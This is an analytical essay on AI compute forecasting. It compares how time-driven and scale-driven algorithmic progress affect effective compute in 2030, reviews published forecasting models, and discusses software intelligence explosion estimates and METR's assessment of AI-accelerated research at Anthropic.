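Longer training runs account for much of the past growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, while the number of chips grew 1.7-fold, their speed 1.4-fold, and the length of runs 1.5-fold. (These multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.2 because Epoch didn't have all three figures for every model.) If runs stopped getting longer, the other two factors would increase compute only 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives the same growth rate for the hardware behind the largest runs.

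Runs can't keep getting longer because a developer that starts earlier has to use older chips and methods. Suppose a run must finish by a certain date, while hardware becomes 1.35 times better value and algorithms three times more efficient each year. Together these improve results 4.05-fold a year, so the value of a run that lasts T years is proportional to:

T × 4.05^(−T)

This is highest when T is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach this length around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). If the largest runs still take only three months, as Nesov assumes, developers could triple their length, but only once.

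The best length for a training run also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they became only 1.5 times more efficient each year, the same formula would put the best length at about 17 months. Slower algorithmic progress could therefore lead to somewhat larger runs, though competition to release new models would probably keep them shorter than the formula suggests.

#### Construction and money

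Bigger projects take longer to build. A developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a new data centre typically takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. If that increase took a year longer, growth would fall to about 2.4-fold a year.

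This effect is hard to measure, and some companies have built much faster than usual. For example, xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The estimate is also for a developer's total compute, so the largest runs could keep their old growth rate for another year or two if developers gave them a bigger share of that total.

Money may be a tighter limit than construction. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to the June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that in the third quarter of 2026 this spending would overtake the cash from the companies' operations. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow, or raise money from investors.

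Their spending has grown by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing capacity every year, so their compute should grow about 2.2-fold a year. For the whole industry's compute to grow fourfold a year, Epoch calculates that spending would have to more than double each year. Even doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of the world's current economic output. That would be hard to finance unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster. The OpenAI projections that Whitfill and colleagues used also show slower compute growth from about 2028.

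#### Running short of text

Data may run short sooner than Epoch's 2024 ranges suggest, because mixture-of-experts models need more text. Nesov estimates that a model that uses one-thirtieth of its parameters at a time should train on about 240 tokens for each parameter in use, compared with Chinchilla's 20. At that ratio, even a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* notes that this exceeds all the unfiltered text that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained before 2023.

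A shortage of text wouldn't prevent larger runs. Nesov estimates that a run of 10^29 FLOP would ideally use 2,000 trillion tokens, ten times the amount of unique data available. The developer could instead train on the data about three times and make the model about three times larger. The run would use as much compute, but the loss would fall less than with enough data.

#### Choosing smaller runs

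Developers may also decide that a bigger run isn't the best use of their chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You said it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use half its chips for three months on one run, because it also needs them for experiments and customers. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6-fold a year. Developers did much larger runs in that period, but these didn't always produce the best models.

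Safety concerns could also delay runs. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer delayed by six weeks can use about 15% less of it by a given date. Delays like this would change the size of runs in 2030 only if they became much longer or spread to the whole industry.

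### Three paths from 2026 to 2030

A reasonable baseline for the largest training run of late 2026 is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly above the two estimates for 2026 models to allow for reinforcement learning. The true figure could be two or three times higher or lower. The table shows how large the largest run would be four years later. The last two columns assume that the run lasts three months at 40% utilisation, and that the developer starts with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and increases it 2.5-fold a year, reaching 170 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030.

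| Yearly growth in training compute | Largest run in late 2030 (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the developer's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5 × 10^29 | 82 million | 48% |
| 2 times | 3 × 10^28 | 5 million | 3% |
| None | 2 × 10^27 | 0.3 million | 0.2% |

Fourfold growth is plausible until about 2028, because much of the hardware is already planned, but it is less likely to last until 2030. The run in the table would take nearly half the developer's compute for three months, or about a sixth for nine months. It would be 2.5 times as large as the run Epoch said in 2024 would be feasible, though still within Epoch's ranges for chips and for power across several sites. The chance that growth averages fourfold or more is perhaps one in five.

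Twofold growth would be a clear slowdown, but it could happen without a crisis. Meta's planned 2028 site could complete the 2030 training run on this path in about four months, so a chip shortage is unlikely to be the cause. Investors might become less willing to pay for new data centres, or developers might prefer to use their compute on experiments and customers. The chance of growth this slow or slower is perhaps one in four.

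The most likely outcome is somewhere between these two paths. If the largest run keeps the same length and the same share of a developer's compute, and that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 8 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030. If it instead becomes three times longer, it will reach 2.3 × 10^29. Nesov's forecast of 10^29 for 2030 pretraining falls within this range, as does Epoch's original figure of 2 × 10^29. Nesov expects nearly fourfold yearly growth until 2029 and then only about 25% in 2030, partly because developers would reserve their newest chips for serving customers.

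There is perhaps a one in twenty chance that raw compute doesn't grow at all for four years. Several existing data centres could already complete a larger run than the baseline, so growth would stop only if developers chose to hold back or governments made them. The no-growth path is still useful for comparison, because with raw compute fixed, any rise in effective compute has to come from better algorithms or data.

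## What effective compute does each assumption give for 2030?

The largest training run of late 2026 used about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. By late 2030, the largest run could be 256 times as large if training compute quadruples every year, 16 times as large if it doubles every year, or the same size if growth stops. The effective compute of those runs depends on what has been driving algorithmic progress.

To compare the assumptions fairly, we fit each one to the same past growth. If training compute and experiment compute both grew fourfold a year, and the gain from better algorithms and data appeared to grow threefold, then effective compute grew 12-fold a year. The fourfold and threefold rates are close to published estimates, although the threefold rate is very uncertain.

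### Four explanations for the same trend

If the gain depends on time alone, it triples every year and so grows by a factor of 3^4, or 81, over four years.

If the gain from algorithmic progress depends on training scale alone, it grows as a power of training compute, C. Quadrupling C has to triple the gain, so the exponent is log 3 / log 4, or 0.79. Effective compute is C times the gain, so it grows as C^1.79. If compute only doubles each year, the gain grows by a factor of 2^0.79, or 1.73, per year, and by a factor of 9 over four years. If compute stays flat, the gain doesn't grow.

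An even mixture assumes that time and scale contribute equally to the yearly tripling, a factor of 1.73 each. The time factor stays the same every year, but the scale factor grows with compute as C^0.40, so it falls to 1.32 if compute only doubles each year. The algorithmic gain then grows 2.28-fold a year, or 27-fold in four years.

The mixture is close to the largest gain that researchers have measured at several scales. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the transformer's compute to the power of 0.39. If compute grows fourfold a year, this effect supplies about half of a threefold yearly gain on a log scale. The exponent would have to be about twice as large for scale to explain the whole gain.

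The last assumption is that experiment compute, E, determines how quickly researchers find improvements. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, the algorithmic multiplier A rises at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. The calculation is easiest when β is 1, because A then drops out of the right-hand side. To match the past, λ has to be 0.79. With A and E both set to 1 at the end of 2026, the equation becomes:

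rate of increase of A = ln 3 × E^0.79

The factor of ln 3, about 1.1, makes A start out growing at its old rate. Adding up the increases over four years gives:

- If E quadruples every year, E^0.79 triples every year, and A reaches 81.
- If E doubles every year, E^0.79 grows 1.73-fold a year, and A reaches 17.
- If E stays at its 2026 level, A rises by 1.1 each year and reaches 5.4.

Multiplying each gain by the growth in raw compute gives effective compute as a multiple of the 2026 run, whose gain is set to 1. The table shows these multiples, with the equivalent in FLOP in brackets. They are illustrative calculations from the assumptions above, not published forecasts.

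| What drives the gain | Compute grows 4 times a year | Compute grows 2 times a year | Compute doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 20,736 (4 × 10^31) | 1,296 (2.6 × 10^30) | 81 (1.6 × 10^29) |
| Even mixture of time and training scale | 20,736 (4 × 10^31) | 432 (8.6 × 10^29) | 9 (1.8 × 10^28) |
| Experiment compute, β = 1 | 20,736 (4 × 10^31) | 272 (5.4 × 10^29) | 5.4 (1.1 × 10^28) |
| Training scale alone | 20,736 (4 × 10^31) | 144 (2.9 × 10^29) | 1 (2 × 10^27) |

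### Why the first column agrees

As long as compute quadruples every year, a gain that triples every year gives the same result as one that triples with every quadrupling of compute. Over four years, both are 81-fold (3⁴). The experiment-driven gain also stays at its old rate, because nothing has changed for the researchers.

If compute only doubles each year, it quadruples twice in four years. The scale-driven gain then triples twice instead of four times, which makes it 9 times smaller than the time-driven gain. With no compute growth, it never triples and is 81 times smaller. If compute grew more than fourfold a year, the order would reverse, and the scale-driven gain would be the largest.

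The most likely compute path lies between the first two columns. At 2.5-fold annual growth in the largest training run, in line with new AI computing capacity, effective compute in 2030 is about 3,200 times the 2026 level if time drives algorithmic progress and 710 times if scale does, a 4.4-fold difference.

### Momentum in research

If compute doubles each year, scale-driven and experiment-driven gains both eventually slow to the same rate, 1.73-fold a year. But the experiment-driven gain slows gradually, because the number of experiments developers can run keeps rising from its 2026 level, though less quickly than before. In the calculation above, this gain grows 2.5-fold in the first year, then 2.0-fold, 1.9-fold and 1.8-fold.

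Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment because it is quick. In the calculation above, the growth rate falls halfway to its new level in about nine months. But over only four years, leaving the adjustment out would reduce the middle figure from 272 to 144, the same as for training scale alone.

The result also depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Keeping the ratio of λ to β at 0.79 preserves the fit to the past. If β is 0.5, the slowdown figure rises from 272 to 400 and the no-growth figure from 5.4 to 10. If β is 2, the two figures fall to about 200 and 3. The slowdown figure always stays well below the time-driven figure of 1,296.

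Researchers' labour could make a larger difference. With labour included and β = 1, refitting the equation to the same past gives about 490 in the slowdown and 13 with no compute growth. Both figures are slightly above the even mixture's because hiring continues at the old rate. Whitfill and colleagues point out that hiring and compute both depend on investment, so they may well slow together. If both grew half as fast, the slowdown figure would return to 272.

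The last column also assumes that experiment compute stops growing when training runs do. If a rule capped only the final training runs and experiment compute kept quadrupling, the experiment-driven figure would be 81 instead of 5.4, and the scale-driven figure would still be 1.

### If algorithms improve 10 times a year

Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10 times a year. The choice between the assumptions matters more when they are fitted to this faster rate. The table shows effective compute in 2030, as a multiple of the 2026 run's, if training compute and experiment compute both double every year.

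| What drives the gain | Past gain of 3 times a year | Past gain of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 1,296 | 160,000 |
| Even mixture of time and training scale | 432 | 16,000 |
| Experiment compute, β = 1 | 272 | 3,200 |
| Training scale alone | 144 | 1,600 |

The time-driven and scale-driven figures now differ by a factor of 100, because compute still quadruples two fewer times and each missing quadrupling would have multiplied the scale-driven gain by 10 instead of 3.

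The scale-driven figure is harder to believe at this rate. It requires the gain to grow as C^1.66, so the new methods' scaling exponent would have to be 2.66 times the old one. The transformer's exponent is only about 1.4 times the LSTM's. Ho notes in his review for Epoch AI that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply progress of only about 2.2 times a year, even when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP. If algorithms do improve 10 times a year, much of the gain must come from better data or something else the experiments omitted, which may or may not depend on scale.

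A factor of 100 is therefore better treated as an upper bound on how much the estimates differ than as a typical difference. The estimates for time alone and for the even mixture differ by a factor of 10.

### Counting in 2026 FLOP

The scale-driven figures measure effective compute against an older method with a flatter scaling curve. Effective compute measured against the best method of 2026 grows only as fast as raw compute unless researchers find new methods.

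| What drives the gain | Compute grows 4 times a year | Compute grows 2 times a year | Compute doesn't grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 20,736 | 1,296 | 81 |
| Even mixture | 2,304 | 144 | 9 |
| Training scale alone | 256 | 16 | 1 |

The time-driven row doesn't change, because under that assumption new methods help equally at every scale. The mixture row keeps only the half of its gain that comes from new methods.

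The assumptions now give different values in the first column, but they still predict equally good models. In the scale-driven case, increasing compute 256-fold with the 2026 method lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage as increasing it 20,736-fold with the old method.

This matters when a forecaster compares effective compute with the amount needed for some capability. Suppose automating AI research would take 1,000 times the compute of the 2026 run using 2026 methods. If scale drives the gain and compute stays on trend, the 2030 run provides only 256 times as much, which is not enough. Comparing the 1,000 with 20,736 would wrongly suggest that developers had passed the requirement, because it counts the 2026 methods' growing advantage over the old method twice. The 20,736 is measured in the old method's FLOP, and in those units the requirement is 1,000^1.79, or about 240,000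 times the 2026 run.

The agreement in the original table therefore helps only forecasters who extend the historical trend in capabilities. They don't need to know what drives the gain, as long as compute stays on trend. Anyone who instead extrapolates the scaling curve of today's models has to know how much of the past gain came from new methods, even if compute growth never slows.

### What published forecasts assume

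None of the main published forecasting models lets an algorithm's gain grow with training scale. They differ in whether a compute slowdown delays the discovery of new methods.

#### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It used a method called the Direct Approach to estimate the compute required, then calculated the chance that developers would have that much by each year. In each simulation, transformative AI arrives when:

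algorithmic multiplier × spending on the training run × FLOP per dollar > FLOP required

The simulations treat algorithmic progress as purely time-driven, so the multiplier depends only on the calendar year, up to a limit. It typically grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and the median limit is a factor of about 160,000. Spending can't exceed a small share of the world's economic output, so growth in raw compute eventually slows, but this doesn't slow the multiplier's growth.

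The choice of units may also inflate the forecast. The forecast's compute requirement is based on the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumes 2023 algorithms. Its rate of algorithmic progress is based on the history of image recognition, adjusted for other kinds of AI. If part of that historical rate came from using old methods in larger training runs, the forecast counts some of their benefit twice, because 2023 algorithms already include those methods. This error would remain even if growth in compute never slowed. With default settings, the forecast gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

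#### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model of how AI could affect the world economy. Software efficiency, S, rises with spending on software research:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × spending^λ × remaining room for improvement

The first three terms resemble the equation of Whitfill and colleagues, with money in place of experiment compute. The last term falls from 1 to 0 as S approaches a maximum, which is 10,000 times its 2025 level by default. If research would otherwise triple S every year, this limit alone would reduce the four-year gain from 81-fold to about 33-fold. Users can set the maximum anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times its 2025 level, so the effect can be much stronger or almost absent.

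In this model, the effect of a compute slowdown on algorithms depends on its cause. A shortage of money would reduce spending on software research as well as on chips. A shortage of chips could leave research spending intact, or increase it if investors moved their money there. Users can also simulate a cap on large training runs, under which S could keep rising.

In GATE, once researchers find an improvement, it multiplies all compute by the same factor. Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations, since a single measure of effective compute can't represent gains that vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite GATE as a forecast that assumes smooth efficiency gains regardless of compute level. That is accurate for the effect of a known improvement, but the rate at which new ones are found in GATE depends on spending.

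#### AI 2027

Gundlach and colleagues make the same criticism of AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI progresses from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), rough notes that informed a later update to the group's timelines, also treats software and compute as separate trends. It puts software progress at 2.5 to 2.8 times a year, citing Epoch AI's study of language models.

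The criticism has little effect on the scenario's dates. Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027, because the world's supply of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year and the company's share of it 1.5-fold. That rate is close enough to fourfold that time-driven and scale-driven gains would differ by a factor of only 1.5 after three years.

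The choice would matter more if the scenario's events took longer. Dean expected limits on silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Chips also improve about 1.35-fold a year, so the computing power of each year's new chips would then grow only 1.7-fold a year. Anyone who keeps the scenario's assumptions but moves its events into the 2030s would have to decide how the slowdown would affect algorithmic progress.

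Such a delay looked likely in early 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They also expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow AI progress further unless automated research made up for it.

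#### The AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a compute slowdown directly affects algorithmic progress. Progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run and on their research taste, meaning their skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. Running experiments takes both compute and coding work, and AI gradually takes over the coding. In the default settings, the elasticity of substitution between compute and coding work is about 0.87, near the low end of the range that Forethought considers plausible. Abundant coding can therefore make up for only some of the missing compute.

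Software efficiency then multiplies training compute by the same factor at every scale. The model is closest to the experiment-compute row of the first table, with labour and automation added. This choice strongly affects its results, because most of the progress towards human-level AI comes from software in most of its simulations.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the model so that a developer must complete a training run before benefiting from better software. This makes extremely fast progress less likely, but it affects when a developer receives the gain rather than making the size of the gain depend on scale.

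The update also explains how the model sets the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The original method extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The new version adds methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

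A simplified version of the last method leaves out compute growth entirely. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, and the date would be the same even if compute stopped growing. The full model does account for compute, because it calculates when developers will have the necessary effective compute.

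In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal based on the same group's work, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting research and development on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for this work, so the limit would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3, or about one year of growth at the old fourfold rate. In the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues, a cut of that size would also eventually leave algorithms about a year behind. If time alone drove progress, the limit wouldn't slow algorithms at all.

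According to Ho, models of how AI could speed up its own development treat software progress as the result of either research effort alone or research effort combined with experiment compute. He knows of no such model that also includes the growth of training runs. Estimates of the effect of research effort that are based on past trends may therefore include gains that came from larger runs.

### The effect on timelines

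The differences can also be expressed as delays. Take a capability that requires 20,736 times the effective compute of the 2026 run, measured against the older method, which developers would reach at the end of 2030 on the old trend. If compute only doubles each year, and continues to do so after 2030, they reach it on these dates:

| What drives the gain | Date reached |
|---|---|
| Time alone | Mid-2032 |
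| Even mixture | Mid-2033 |
| Experiment compute, β = 1 | Mid-2034 |
| Training scale alone | End of 2034 |

The slowdown delays the capability by about a year and a half in the best case and four years in the worst. But these estimates assume that forecasters know how much effective compute the capability requires, and nobody knows this for automated AI research.

#### When the requirement is uncertain

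Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the requirement follows a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The forecaster then thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true requirement is within a factor of 1,000 of the central estimate. The chance that developers meet the requirement by 2030 is the share of the curve below the effective compute they will have then.

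In the slowdown case, the time-driven figure is 9 times the scale-driven one, a gap of 0.95 orders of magnitude, or 0.32 standard deviations. The gap affects the chance of reaching the requirement most when the central estimate of the requirement is halfway between the two figures on a log scale, at 432 times the 2026 run. That chance is then 56% if time drives the gain and 44% if scale does, a difference of about 13 percentage points before rounding.

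If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the gap is a factor of 100, or 0.67 standard deviations, and the largest possible difference is about 26 percentage points (37% versus 63%). On the more likely path, where compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms appeared to improve threefold, that difference is about 9 points.

The effect is smaller when the central estimate is far from what developers will have. If the estimate is a million times the 2026 run, the chance of reaching it in the threefold slowdown case is 17% if gains depend on time and 10% if they depend on scale.

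Forecasters can also rule out requirements that the 2026 run would already have met. The Direct Approach makes a similar adjustment for the largest run of its time. Removing those values from the bell curve makes the remaining ones more likely and raises the maximum differences from 13 and 26 points to about 17 and 29. A more confident forecaster, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, would see maximum differences of 37 and 68 points even without removing any values.

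#### Comparison with the other uncertainties

The assumption about algorithms also determines how much a compute slowdown matters. If compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, effective compute in 2030 is 16 times lower if algorithmic gains depend on time and 144 times lower if they depend on scale. With the wide bell curve, the slowdown can reduce the chance of reaching the requirement by up to 16 percentage points in the first case and 28 in the second. A forecaster who assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute could therefore miss almost half of the slowdown's effect on that chance.

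The past rate of algorithmic progress matters at least as much as its cause. If gains depend on time alone and compute doubles each year, raising the rate from 3x to 10x a year multiplies effective compute in 2030 by 123. This can change the probability by as much as 27 points, about twice the effect of replacing time-driven gains with scale-driven ones at the lower rate.

Forecasts of transformative AI can depend heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which based the compute requirement partly on estimates for the human brain, put the median date at around 2050. Ho cites an argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

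#### Forecasts that end before the slowdown

The choice between assumptions matters least to forecasters who expect automated research very soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even if compute growth had already fallen to twofold, the time-driven and scale-driven figures would differ by a factor of only 1.7 at the end of 2027. With the wide bell curve, that difference changes the probability by at most 3 percentage points.

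The choice of assumption has more effect on the later part of a forecast. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Halstead's date for the same probability was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070. If an Automated Coder takes that long, compute growth will almost certainly have slowed first, and the forecast will depend on whether algorithms can keep improving without that growth.

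## Could automated research raise effective compute without larger training runs?

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they start finding better algorithms much faster than people can, effective compute could keep rising quickly even after training runs stop growing. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, which would find further improvements. If this feedback loop keeps speeding up without more hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

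### The returns parameter

Each improvement in algorithms has two opposite effects on the next one. It adds research labour, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) represents this with an equation much like the one Whitfill and colleagues use for experiment compute. In simplified form, it reads:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ / A^β

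A is the algorithmic multiplier and L is research labour. Here λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up the search when experiment compute is fixed, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, doubling A lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r, and the threshold for an explosion is r = 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes 7% less time than the one before. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer.

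Nobody can measure λ and β directly, so researchers usually estimate r from the past:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

This works because steady growth in research inputs eventually makes A grow λ/β times as fast as the inputs. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so if research inputs doubled every year while efficiency tripled, r would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

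The 2025 paper puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for compute bottlenecks and for AI researchers becoming smarter. That gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, at least at first. The paper also assumes that software can improve by only another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and r falls as software approaches that limit.

Automation would still matter a great deal if r were below 1. The paper's median guess is that full automation would immediately make software progress 8 times as fast. If efficiency had been tripling each year and r were 0.8, as in the example above, progress would begin to slow from that pace straight away, but efficiency would still rise about 550-fold in the first year.

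In a newer model by Tadepalli, an explosion requires AI both to take over research tasks quickly and to become cheaper to run quickly. This happens in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor. Because the simulations are split almost evenly, a moderate error in the measured rate could change whether an explosion is the more likely outcome.

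### How larger training runs inflate the estimate

Anson Ho argued in February 2026, in the review for Epoch AI, that most estimates of r contain two errors that bias them in opposite directions. They use the 2024 figure of threefold algorithmic progress per year, which Ho considers too low. They also attribute all of that progress to research, although some of it came from using known methods in larger training runs. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would be roughly fixed, so the progress from larger runs would disappear.

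The table shows both corrections, assuming for illustration that research inputs doubled every year.

| Past algorithmic progress | r if none of it came from larger runs | r if half of it did | r if all of it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 times a year | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 |

If progress was really 10 times a year instead of 3, r should roughly double, because 10 is only about twice 3 on a logarithmic scale. Ho expects r to rise several-fold. If half of the faster progress came from larger runs, the two corrections nearly cancel, and r is 1.7 instead of 1.6.

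The best available measurement suggests that the second correction is large. When Forethought recalculated the results of Gundlach and colleagues at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, the logarithmic rate of progress halved. Halving the median r of 1.2 gives 0.6, well below the threshold. However, that calculation leaves out better data and reinforcement learning.

Ho suggests that automated researchers might get around the problem by finding a method with a much steeper scaling curve, or many smaller improvements that help at any scale. They might also make rapid progress by building better training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Ho thinks such discoveries are probably hard, since human researchers would otherwise have made them already, but accepts that a very large number of excellent automated researchers might make them. Ho came to think an explosion was less likely, though still possible,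 and put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year at about 15%.

### Does the correction have to be large?

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that larger runs inflate estimates of r but argues that the effect is probably small. The error depends on how much training compute grows between when researchers discover a method and when they measure its gain. If mixture-of-experts gave a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25, someone who measured it only after years of scaling would credit researchers with far more progress than they could have made at fixed compute.

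Davidson thinks AI companies measure their progress much more often than that. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The natural way to measure progress is to ask how much compute the 2025 method would have needed to match the new model. To estimate r, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 method using only 10^25 FLOP, then make the same comparison.

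| | 2026 method at full scale | 2026 method at 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used (FLOP) | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute the 2025 method would need (FLOP) | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The correction lowers the year's gain from about 3.3 to 2.5. Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, and log 2.5 is 76% of log 3.3, the correction would lower r by about a quarter. If the median r of 1.2 came from measurements like these, it would fall to 0.9, below the threshold.

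Measuring more often reduces the error. If the company compared its newest methods with the previous ones every four months, training compute would grow only about 1.4-fold between comparisons, and each comparison would cover a third of the year's new methods. The overstatement for the whole year would fall from 33% to about 10%, and the correction would lower r only from 1.2 to 1.1.

Davidson's reply therefore holds if companies measure progress every few months and compare each method with its immediate predecessor. Davidson guesses that they do, and asks them to publish the results. The retraining test should be practical, since in the example it takes a third as much compute as the new model. A developer that trains small models to predict how larger ones will perform may already have most of the data.

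The reply also doesn't solve the problem with the public estimates of r, most of which start from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That study fitted a single trend to models released over more than a decade, and the transformer's gain over the LSTM had years to grow during that period. Public estimates of r therefore need a large correction. Only people inside the companies can tell whether a small one is enough for their own figures.

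### Larger runs may open up new methods

Ho and Davidson treat scale dependence as a reason to lower r, but Forethought's note on scale-dependent algorithms argues that it could also be a reason to raise r. If gains don't depend on scale, researchers draw on the same pool of improvements whatever the size of their training runs. If they do, each level of compute has its own pool, whose methods help only once runs are large enough. A method worth a 3-fold increase in compute today might be worth a 100-fold increase if researchers found it some years later and used it in larger runs.

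In that case, the past is a poor guide to how many improvements remain. An explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 FLOP could use methods that don't help at 10^27. Forethought compares this to human organisations, where good management probably brings larger gains with 10,000 people than with 10.

The argument makes r less certain but doesn't show that it is higher, because a newly opened pool could contain very little. If compute stopped growing when research was automated, no more pools would open, and a huge number of AI researchers might quickly exhaust the current one. Increasing the size of training runs before automation would therefore help more than the same increase afterwards.

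Some methods also lose value as runs grow, which biases estimates of r downwards. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but becomes harmful with enough of it. Such a method appears to contribute less when measured in ever larger runs than it would at fixed compute.

### How much AI already speeds up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, provided the first detailed evidence from inside a leading developer. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

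The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but reported that AI on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

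METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. If algorithmic gains came only from using old methods in larger runs, progress could not speed up unless compute growth did. So something else must have improved, whether or not AI was responsible.

The assessment can't show how much the new methods would help at a fixed scale, because Anthropic's training runs kept growing. METR saw the company's estimates of algorithmic progress, the kind of data Davidson wants published. Anthropic redacted these estimates, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

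#### Is AI the cause?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another explanation for the speed-up in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's acceleration might be the same jump from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's jump, because the coding agents of 2024 were much weaker.

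This would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry, and METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, but outsiders can't check how strongly it supports the 80% estimate. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's faster progress is weak evidence of what automated research could do, and the speedup may fade as the gains from reinforcement learning run out.

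#### What the AI Futures Project concluded

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI assistance alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast and accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

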